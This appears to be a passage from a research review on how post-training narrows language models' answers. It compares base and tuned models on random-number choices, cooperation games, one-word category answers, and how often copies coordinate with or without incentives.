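In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) measured number choices in 15 pairs of base and tuned models, none larger than 8B parameters. Ansari computed the probability of each number directly from the model's token probabilities, including the probability that the model stops after writing it, so the measurements contain no sampling error.

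In all 15 pairs, the tuned model chose less evenly than its base model among the numbers from 1 to 30, but the size of the change varied greatly. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave its most common number 6 percent of the time, so its copies would match on at most 6 percent of their valid answers. When the tuned version's reply had to begin with "Answer: ", it gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996, so its copies would agree 99.9 percent of the time. SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, changed least. The share of its probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the spread even rose from 0.145 to 0.260.

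Ansari then checked which kinds of number the models favoured or avoided. For the range from 1 to 100, the median results were as follows, where 1 means no preference.

| Comparison | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 against the average number in between | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| The number 100 against the average number in between | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiples of 10 against their fair share | 0.92 | 0.00 |
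| Other multiples of 5 against their fair share | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd numbers against even numbers | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models already gave the two ends of the range less often than other numbers, and after tuning, models almost never gave them. Tuning also led models to avoid round numbers, which base models did not do. The preference for odd numbers was less consistent, and a large majority of tuned models showed it only on this longest range.

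Some of these habits resemble human ones. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people asked for an arbitrary digit try to pick one that seems spontaneous, so they rule out even numbers and the ends of the range. Their account does not cover round numbers. Ansari supposes that post-training data carries human habits of number choice, but could not test this because the data are not public.

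The shared habits cannot explain high agreement by themselves. A model that chose evenly among the odd numbers up to 100, leaving out 1 and every multiple of 5, would still have 39 options, and two copies would pick the same number 2.6 percent of the time. For copies to agree nearly 100 percent of the time, the model must pick one particular number almost every time.

The favourite number differs from model to model. On the range from 1 to 30, only three of the 15 pairs had the same favourite before and after tuning. Llama 3.1 8B's favourite changed from 25 to 14. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B, a model from Alibaba, gave 17 most often, with a probability of 0.18, but the tuned version gave 15 with a probability of 0.993 and almost never gave 17. Ansari concludes that tuning makes a model concentrate its answers on a target that the base model's answers do not predict. Copies of one model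 share a favourite, so they agree with each other, but this does not help them match a different model.

On shorter ranges, however, the base models' favourites predicted the tuned models' favourites fairly well. From 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 11 of 16 base models and in 28 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, in line with what West and Potts found. From 1 to 5, it was 3 in 13 of 16 base models and 30 of 33 tuned combinations. On the range up to 30, many base models hardly had a favourite. The base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave its top number, 19, a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for an even choice. With a lead that small, a slight change from tuning could put another number first.

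### Was the final distribution already in the base model?

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) reach a conclusion that seems opposed to Ansari's. They compare post-training to crystallization, in which a liquid hardens around a small seed crystal. On their account, the model settles during SFT on a distribution of answers that the base model could already produce, and later training concentrates that distribution further.

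They tested OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B at four checkpoints each: base, SFT, DPO and final. The 15 tasks included rolling a die and picking an odd number up to 20. For every task, they used 100 openings for the answer, such as "According to my calculations, the number is" and "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

The base models' answers depended heavily on the prompt's opening. When the task was to pick a digit, the most common answer was 7 with one opening and 1 with another. After SFT, the distributions for different openings were nearly the same. SFT therefore removes much of the disagreement that arises when copies receive differently worded prompts.

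Samanta and colleagues then searched the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the distributions after SFT, and called it the seed. The SFT distributions were much closer to the seed than the most distant base distributions were. DPO and reinforcement learning moved more probability onto the options that were already common in the seed. The share on those options grew by a factor of about 1.43 for OLMo 2 and 1.28 for Tulu 3, relative to the base models. Numbers from 1 to 500 were an exception. For open-ended requests, such as naming a random colour, the 100 openings produced no seed.

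Both results can be true because the two studies measure different things. Ansari gave each base model one fixed prompt and checked whether its most likely number stayed the most likely after tuning. Samanta and colleagues already knew the tuned distribution when they searched 100 base distributions for a match. A base model may well match the tuned distribution under some wording, even if nobody can tell beforehand which one. Samanta and colleagues leave predicting the seed before SFT to future work.

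Searching 100 openings also makes a match easy to find. If a base model's favourite digit varied at random from one opening to the next, each of the ten digits would be the favourite in about ten of them. The search would then find a base distribution that peaks at the same digit as the SFT model, whichever digit that was. A low distance to the best of 100 candidates is therefore weak evidence that SFT selected that candidate.

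They also offer a test in which a seed from one family's base model matches the other family's SFT distribution and predicts where that family's later stages put their probability. They again used the SFT results to choose the seed, so only the result for the later stages counts as a prediction. The two families are also not independent cases, because OLMo 2's post-training follows the Tulu 3 recipe. A direct test would be to run the 100 openings on Ansari's pairs and check, for instance, whether any opening makes the base Qwen3 1.7B favour 15.

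### Predicting how people play

Unlike someone picking a random number, a player in a game with several rounds can react to what the other player did. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict such reactions. They gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and compared the model's probabilities with what the person did. The 10,050 decisions came from bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated two-option games.

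The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The result reversed where players had no history to react to. Tuned models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in most comparisons for the opening round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but worse in most from the second round on.

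In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model toward how people are supposed to behave. This helps the model predict simple decisions, but it misses the bluffing and retaliation in longer games.

A model's predictions can correlate better with human choices without its answers being more varied. Suppose a base model gives three offers acceptance probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and its tuned version gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both sets of predictions correlate equally well with any record of human choices, but on each of the first and last offers, two tuned copies would match 68 percent of the time and two base copies only 52 percent. The experiment also tested only prediction, and a model that predicts retaliation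 well might not retaliate when it plays.

### Copies that both cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four chat models play 50 rounds against each other. When the models had to answer with a single word, copies of Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while copies of Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round. In both cases the copies nearly always made the same choice, but the copies that cooperated got higher payoffs than those that defected.

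Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined how the 8B model forms its choice using the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state after each layer into answer probabilities. On prompts where both players had been defecting, the chat model leaned toward defection for most of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 near the end, and the final layer cut it to 0.39. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the probability peaked near 0.99 with no similar drop afterward.

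Tuning therefore seems to weaken a cooperative tendency that pretraining produced. The evidence comes from one base model in one game, and the comparison used an earlier, less controlled set of prompts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The tendency to cooperate depends on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the options Circle and Square and described the game neutrally, cooperation in the three larger models fell from 100 percent to between 36 and 52 percent. Two copies choosing independently at such rates would match only about half the time. The prompt also instructed each player to maximise its own payoff and did not describe the opponent as a copy. The perfect cooperation in the original game is therefore no sign that the models reasoned from their similarity. They did react to a partner's moves, though. When one of the larger models played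 against Llama-3-8B, both ended up defecting.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured cooperation in seven model lineages, each with a base model, an SFT version and a version with further preference training or reinforcement learning. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. When the copies could see the last 40 rounds, both tuned versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six two-option games. In a donation game, where a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the others, cooperation averaged 54 percent for base models, 14 percent after SFT and 10 percent after the later training.

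Cooperation also fell more in the tuned models when they saw a longer record. When the number of visible rounds rose from two to 40, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after later training. Liu and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is a feedback loop in which a copy stops cooperating after a defection, which adds another defection to the record for its partner to react to.

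Results differ greatly between lineages, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game, each player keeps a point or puts it in a pool. In the version below, each contributed point gives every player 0.6 points, so the contributor loses 0.4 but the group gains. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were contributions, with 40 rounds visible.

| Lineage | Base | After SFT | After later training |
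|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.8 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 98.9 | 34.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tulu 3 8B | 98.5 | 37.7 | 26.9 |
| Mistral / Zephyr 7B | 47.9 | 55.9 | 90.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 37.2 | 43.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 17.7 | 56.3 | 52.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.4 |

Three of the seven base models almost always contributed, and the average of about 59 percent doesn't describe any of the seven well. The SmolLM2 base model contributed in at least 99.8 percent of decisions at all four payoff settings Liu and colleagues tried. A player who weighs the payoffs should react when they change, so this looks more like habit, or like continuing the pattern in the visible record, than like strategy.

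Rates of matching and cooperating can also move in different directions. If two copies of DeepSeekMath chose independently at the rates in the table, they would match 98 percent of the time as base models, 55 percent after SFT and 93 percent after later training. The base copies would match by contributing, and the final copies by keeping their points. SFT brought several lineages closer to an even split, which is the opposite of narrowing, so the steady loss of variety in random numbers does not appear in every choice between two moves in a game.

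Some of the models' choices responded to stated incentives. Liu and colleagues gave models identical past records and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99 percent probability. In a game about sharing a common resource, the prospect of another round raised the rate of restraint by an average of 15 percentage points. In the public goods game, it made almost no difference. The models contributed in about 74 percent of decisions even in a final round, where keeping the point always earns more.

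### What can distort a comparison of base and chat models

A base model does not reliably answer a request, so researchers have to write prompts that elicit an answer, and the choice of prompt can affect the result. West and Potts gave the chat models their usual templates and the base model plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording. Ansari showed each base model two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, before the real question. Samanta and colleagues found that a few opening words shift a base model's distribution of answers, so a nearly even spread under one prompt may become a clear peak under another. The range of results across many prompts therefore describes a base model better than any single figure.

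Shapira and colleagues tested for an effect of format by giving the base and tuned models the same one. The base models still won five times as many comparisons as the tuned models when both used plain text, and 5.3 times as many when both used the chat template. They won 9.7 times as many when each model used its own format, so format may explain part of the gap but not most of it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses similar controls for longer texts, keeping the opening words, subject area, model family and length the same for the base and tuned versions.

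Comparisons can also mislead when a model often fails to give a valid answer, because most studies discard invalid replies and analyze only the rest. That method would have made the base version of Mistral 7B appear to choose numbers most evenly in Ansari's data, but only 2.7 percent of its probability was on a valid number followed by a stop, so Ansari excluded it. Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair in which either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the permitted answers. When they removed the structured format from the end of the prompt, the base models' probability on those answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

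If researchers count invalid answers as failures to match, part of any rise in agreement comes from the model learning to answer. The base version of Gemma 3 1B gave a valid number only 34 percent of the time when asked for one from 1 to 30. If tuning had taught it to answer every time and changed nothing else, its copies would have matched on a number more than eight times as often, because a match requires a valid number from both copies.

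Sampling settings are easier to control. West and Potts raised the temperature of the tuned 8B models until their next-token distributions were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model, because much of the extra spread went to invalid answers. Ansari tested top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. At temperature 1 and a total of 95 percent, this had little effect on most distributions. At temperature 0.7, it raised the share of the most common number for the small model Qwen3 0.6B from 58 to 80 percent on one machine and from 58 to 68 percent on another.

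In games with two options, truncation can have a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 80 percent of the probability. If a model gives one of two single-token answers a probability of 73 percent, that temperature raises it to just over 80 percent, and truncation then removes the other answer. Their models wrote a short rationale before choosing, so runs could still diverge in the rationale. Even so, these settings may have helped produce the near-total cooperation of some base models.

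Written reasoning is harder to hold constant between base and chat models. Ansari switched it off in the Qwen3 chat models because otherwise their first token would open a block of reasoning instead of giving a number. West and Potts also measured immediate answers. But reasoning can reverse a choice. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, copies of Llama-3-70B matched each other both with and without reasoning, but they always cooperated when they answered in one word and almost always defected when they reasoned step by step first.

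## Which training stage narrows the answers, and what the base model already favoured

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version shows how much post-training changed the answers, but not which stage changed them. A few developers publish the checkpoints in between, and several research groups tested these in 2026. Two groups found that most of the narrowing happens during SFT, one attributed it to DPO, and one traced it back to the base model. They often tested the same models, so much of their disagreement comes from how they measured variety.

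### One base model, three kinds of post-training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the base model OLMo 3 7B through three kinds of post-training, which they call lineages.

- **Think.** SFT used about 2.3 million examples with written reasoning, all produced by two teacher models. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
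- **Instruct.** The stages came in the same order, but the SFT examples came from more sources and contained no reasoning.
- **RL-Zero.** Six models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

Every model gave 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. A separate model turned each final answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The distance is 0 for answers with the same meaning and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

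| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Two lineages with the same three training stages lost their variety at different stages, so knowing the training method isn't enough to tell how much it narrows a model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. A model trained on the output of two teachers learns their limited range, as expected from the SFT loss. Think then had little variety left for DPO to remove, while Instruct had much more.

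However, the Instruct lineage's SFT began from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62 percent, not from the base model, and this second round of SFT brought the loss down to 38 percent. SFT on broader data can therefore restore some of the variety that SFT on narrow data removed. The second round changed more than the number of teachers, since it also dropped the written reasoning and added new kinds of task. Karouzos and colleagues add that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

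The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but they improved little. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished Think model. Reinforcement learning can also remove much more variety, as it did in the Instruct lineage, where that stage removed 37 percent of the base model's variety on the same problems, though only 5 percent on average across all tasks.

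Some variety is lost only because the model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent of the loss remained. The figure was 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for one set of coding problems and under 10 percent for another.

Requests such as "name a city" have almost no wrong answers, so when a chat model's answers to them narrow, nearly all the answers it loses must be acceptable ones.

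Whether post-training appears to increase or reduce variety also depends on the measure. In the story task, the finished Think model used a much wider range of words and phrases, relative to story length, than the base model (0.80 compared with 0.23). But its stories were closer to each other in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

### What similarity scores can show

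Embeddings capture meaning better than word counts do, but a similarity score is still not an agreement rate. This is a problem in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of how similar language models' answers are. It covers more than 70 models and gives detailed results for 25. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each.

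Jiang and colleagues scored pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance that Karouzos and colleagues used. Answers from a single model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish whether pretraining, post-training or something else caused the similarity.

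Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, which alone raises their similarity score. In responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8.

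Some convergence remains after accounting for the objection. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated requests only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Copies that need to coordinate fail if one answers "river" and another answers "thief". Answers can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and never agree, and no formula converts similarity into an agreement rate. Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted ideas directly, by having a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 responses from 15 recent models, and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 responses from the models in the original study.

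Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent used a river, so two of them picked at random would match at least 72 percent of the time. For this request, the labels support the original paper's main claim better than the similarity scores did, but they contradict one detail. The paper described a second cluster of responses around the idea of time as a weaver, yet only 3.3 percent of the original responses mentioned weaving.

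Metaphors for time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so metaphors for the other topics should match less often. It is also unclear how much the models differ from people, because neither team had usable human answers to the same requests, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

### Copies of one model and copies of different models

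Two different models, like two copies with different prompts, draw from different distributions. The chance that they match is again the sum, over all answers, of one model's probability p times the other's probability q. This chance can't exceed the average of the two models' own agreement rates. For each answer, (p − q)² can't be negative, so pq is at most half of p² + q², and summing over all answers gives the bound. Strong agreement between models therefore implies strong agreement between copies, but copies of one model can match every time on an answer that no other model gives.

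*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) collected data on both kinds of agreement without embeddings. It sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, eight times each. Two answers count as the same only if the words match after correcting for plurals and spelling variants.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the models' answers. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees and hammer 95 percent of the tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58 percent. Asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The one-word instruction did not create these favourites. When Parikh dropped it, oak still led with 95 percent. Names of people were an exception, as the most common painter changed from Picasso in one-word answers to Vincent van Gogh in free ones.

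These pooled figures also give a minimum for how often two copies of the same model agree. Every model contributed about the same number of answers, so the average probability of oak was about 0.95. The chance that two copies both say oak is the square of their model's probability of oak, and an average of squares is never lower than the square of the average. Averaged over the models, two copies therefore name the same tree at least 90 percent of the time. For "pick a word", the same calculation gives a minimum of only 21 percent.

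To compare individual models, Parikh scored how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share of the other models' answers. A word that makes up half of those answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. Parikh added one to every count so that an answer no other model gave would get a high but finite score. A model's overall score is the average surprisal of its answers.

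| Model | Surprisal | Different answers in eight runs (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 3.6 |
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 5.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of all 105 models. In most categories it gave the same word in all eight runs. Even if its runs split evenly in every category where it gave two words, any two runs would match more than 85 percent of the time on average. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest score, and two of its runs matched less than half the time.

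Across the panel, models with more surprising answers also tended to vary more from run to run, with a correlation of 0.85. Claude Fable 5, however, gave some surprising answers consistently. It named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, where most models said cheddar and apple. Its copies would coordinate perfectly with each other on either question but would usually fail to coordinate with a copy of another model.

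Models that avoid the most common answer still tend to converge on the same substitute. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 percent of the inventor answers other than Edison.

Parikh compared the models with people in 20 categories, using published records of what American students wrote first when they listed examples of a category. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When listing trees, for instance, 31 percent of the students wrote oak first. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States. The models almost never named it and spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

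The procedures differed because the students wrote long lists and the models gave a single word. Pooling eight runs per model also mixes variation within models with variation between them. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the top answer received 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the students' across the 14 categories with complete human data. Neither the students nor the models had a partner to match, so the result suggests that models would match much more often than people even without a reason to.

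### How much the base model already favoured

The census also covers four open models whose developers published checkpoints. Parikh ran each checkpoint 20 times per request and measured how often it gave the most common answer from the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
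| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 15% | not tested | not tested | 40% |

SFT had the largest effect wherever Parikh could test it separately. The answers of OLMo 3.1 32B became less varied at each stage, with entropy falling from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after SFT, 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. If the entropy is H bits, two runs agree with a probability of at least 2 to the power of −H. After correcting the entropies for the small number of runs, this means that two runs matched at least 6 percent of the time in the base model, 36 percent after SFT, 42 percent after DPO and 44 percent after reinforcement learning.

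Part of the jump at SFT comes from learning to answer at all, so Parikh also examined the base models' probabilities directly. For each category, the test compared the probabilities a base model gave to the most common answers from the 105 models, about six answers on average. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with the 17 percent expected from a random ranking of six candidates.

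In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 percent both before and after SFT, but the preference grew stronger. The favourite's average share of the probability on the candidates rose from 0.44 to 0.58. On this evidence, SFT mostly strengthened preferences that pretraining had produced. However, all the candidates are words that chat models give, so the test would miss a word that the base model prefers and SFT suppresses. In roughly a third or more of the categories, the base model also preferred a different candidate.

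Word frequency does not explain these preferences. The models' favourite was the most common English word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12 percent of answers, not 63 percent. Models may instead learn in pretraining which examples people tend to give of a category, but Parikh did not test this.

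In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the origin of the favourites by changing the prompts given to base models. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the completions were fairly varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87 percent of its completions. Two copies would therefore match at least 76 percent of the time without any post-training. The base versions of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B most often compared time to a thief, in 85 and 76 percent of completions respectively.

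Time was again the strongest case. For nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, the most common comparison's share ranged from 16 to 56 percent. The result also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama three well-known metaphors as examples, 82 percent of its completions used a river metaphor, compared with 27 percent when they gave it three less conventional ones.

A base model's favourite answer can change after post-training. As a base model, OLMo 3 7B preferred to compare time to a thief, but in the examples that Fortier and colleagues print, its SFT, DPO and final versions all compare time to a river. The requests were worded differently, so training may not be the only cause. Base models seem to have several possible favourites, and a prompt or a set of training examples can affect which one appears. Similarly, Samanta and colleagues found that a few opening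 words changed a base model's preferred digit in random choices.

Fortier and colleagues also controlled the SFT data, training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The model learned the format and showed clear favourites for most of the five topics, though none of the training examples contained them. In further training runs, they added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent. When it used the sixth most common, the share reached only 1 to 12 percent. Comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, never appeared in the output.

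They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up limits this claim, because the model did adopt the sandwich metaphor once it appeared five to seven times in the training data. Production datasets contain far more than a thousand examples and can easily repeat an idea that often.

The word "serendipity" is probably a real case of this. Parikh asked the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word and got 199 valid answers, none of which was "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, given 27 times out of 198. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of these show a model using a tool that returns random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh notes that this is a correlation. Retraining the model without those examples would directly test whether they caused the change.

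The base model gave only 199 answers, so its true probability for the word could still be as high as 1.5 percent, and SFT may have amplified a very weak preference. Even so, SFT turned a word that the base model hardly ever chose into the most common answer. The word's share then fell from 14 to 7 percent after DPO, and to 2 percent after reinforcement learning. The smaller OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B did not produce the word in 50 tries at any stage.

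### Why the studies blame different stages

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the census and attributes the narrowing to DPO. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a chat model built on the base model Mistral 7B. Liu asked the base, SFT and DPO versions 200 questions about common misconceptions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared enough two-letter sequences. All ten answers fell into a single group on 0 percent of questions for the base model, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4 percent after DPO.

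With 200 questions, that is an increase from zero to three after SFT and eight after DPO, so the case against DPO depends on five questions. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so by this measure each stage accounts for about half of the narrowing.

The single-group measure also tends to overstate the effect of whichever stage comes last. Like unanimity among ten copies, ten identical answers are rare until a model strongly favours one answer. SFT could raise an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 and barely change the measure, and then a smaller increase from DPO would appear to cause all the narrowing.

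Parikh, Fortier and colleagues, and Liu all tested Tülu 3 8B, which makes it useful for comparing their measures. However, Fortier and colleagues used an updated release, Tülu 3.1, and Liu did not report DPO separately.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answers that match the most common answer of 105 models | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Entropy of one-word answers, in bits | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
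| Groups among ten answers, by shared letters | 9.0 | not reported | 9.3 |
| Average cosine similarity of full answers | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In the last row, DPO made the answers much more alike. The other rows show almost no change after SFT, or slightly more variety. Length and layout may explain some of the conflict. If DPO trains a model to write fuller answers in a standard format, the answers may become more similar in their embeddings and less similar in their letters, while the model's choice of tree stays the same. Liu's tests show how much such figures depend on answer length and the method of grouping. When Qwen3-14B could write 200 tokens instead of 40, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32 to 8 percent. In a larger test, grouping the answers by embeddings instead of letters raised that share from 40 to 79 percent.

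The similarity scores also weaken Fortier and colleagues' argument that convergence was already strong before DPO. They tested four tuned models on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT. But Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model and many of the same requests, and found that even answers with different ideas score 0.70 to 0.72. The two OLMo 3 models scored well above that level after SFT. Tülu 3 8B did not, so its answers may have converged mainly during DPO, at least on long-form requests.

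Training data and the rest of the pipeline account for other differences. Zephyr's DPO used a single dataset of 60,000 comparisons, whereas Tülu 3 used several and added reinforcement learning. The final Tülu model scored 0.5 percent on Liu's single-group test, and Zephyr scored 4 percent. Qwen3-14B, the most strongly narrowed model in the study, rose from 1 percent as a base model to 28.5 percent as a chat model, but Alibaba has not published its SFT checkpoint, so it is unclear which stage was responsible. A stage's effect also depends on the stages before it, as the two OLMo lineages show, because DPO cannot remove variety that SFT has already removed.

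Of these tests, the ones with one-word answers are most like a coordination game. In those tests, SFT made the biggest difference in all three models with published intermediate checkpoints. For long answers, the evidence does not support attributing the narrowing to the same stage in every model.

### Newer releases and written reasoning

New releases in the census are not always more conventional than their predecessors, which suggests that post-training does not always narrow models further. Surprisal fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's surprisal also fell until Opus 4.5, then partly recovered to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were back near 1.3. When Parikh compared only models of similar size and price, there was no clear trend across the six main developers.

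The sharpest contrast is between two DeepSeek models. The v3-0324 model gave the same word in all eight runs in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. According to DeepSeek's documentation, v3.2 was developed from the earlier model through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, without a separate pretraining run. The gap in surprisal, 1.61 against 3.23, shrank by about two thirds at temperature 0, so the new training mostly spread probability more widely around the model's favourite words. A developer can therefore reduce agreement between copies without training a new base model.

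Written reasoning also affects how conventional the answers are. For 25 models in the census that can run with or without it, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning switched off. Of the 25, 22 gave more conventional answers with the usual settings.

Karouzos and colleagues found no such effect on variety. They suppressed the Think models' reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on grade-school mathematics and 32 percent on geometry, but the final answers were as alike as before in nearly every task. Stories became slightly more varied. They conclude that training had built the narrowing into the weights and that reasoning before answering did not cause it.

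The two experiments measured different things. Surprisal depends on other models' answers, so reasoning could lower a model's score by moving it from an unusual favourite answer to a common one, even if its copies agreed exactly as often as before. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety within a model, but only in one small family that had always reasoned during this training, so an empty reasoning block was an unfamiliar input. Many of the census models were built to work with or without reasoning. Surprisal and variation between runs are usually correlated, so reasoning may well have made copies of those models agree more often, but Parikh does not report their agreement with reasoning on and off.

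None of the census prompts mentioned a partner or a reward for matching. If reasoning makes answers more conventional even without these, a rise in agreement when copies reason about a coordination game is not by itself evidence that they reasoned about each other. A test of that has to compare copies that have an incentive to match with copies that don't, and both groups have to reason before answering.

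## Testing whether copies match by default or on purpose

Ballestero and colleagues adapted the design of Mehta and colleagues to language models and asked the same questions under three conditions. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward only if another subject gave the same answer, and the rest earned one only if the two answers differed. Default agreement is how often answers match in the first condition, and strategic agreement is how much that rate changes in the other two.

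The 12 questions asked for a professional athlete, car manufacturer, city, colour, disease, flower, food, geometric shape, letter, month, positive number and character trait. Ballestero and colleagues made the questions open-ended because language models tend to favour the first option in a list. In November 2025, they asked each of 16 chat models every question 50 times per condition, which produced 28,800 answers. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, who each passed a quiz on the rules and then answered all 12 questions under one condition.

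The participants earned one dollar for taking part and could earn a second. In the matching and differing conditions, the second dollar depended on one question and a partner, both drawn at random. The models earned nothing, but their prompt mentioned another LLM facing the same choice and a reward for matching or differing, so for a model the incentive is just part of its instructions.

| Pair | Just answer | Match | Differ |
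|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

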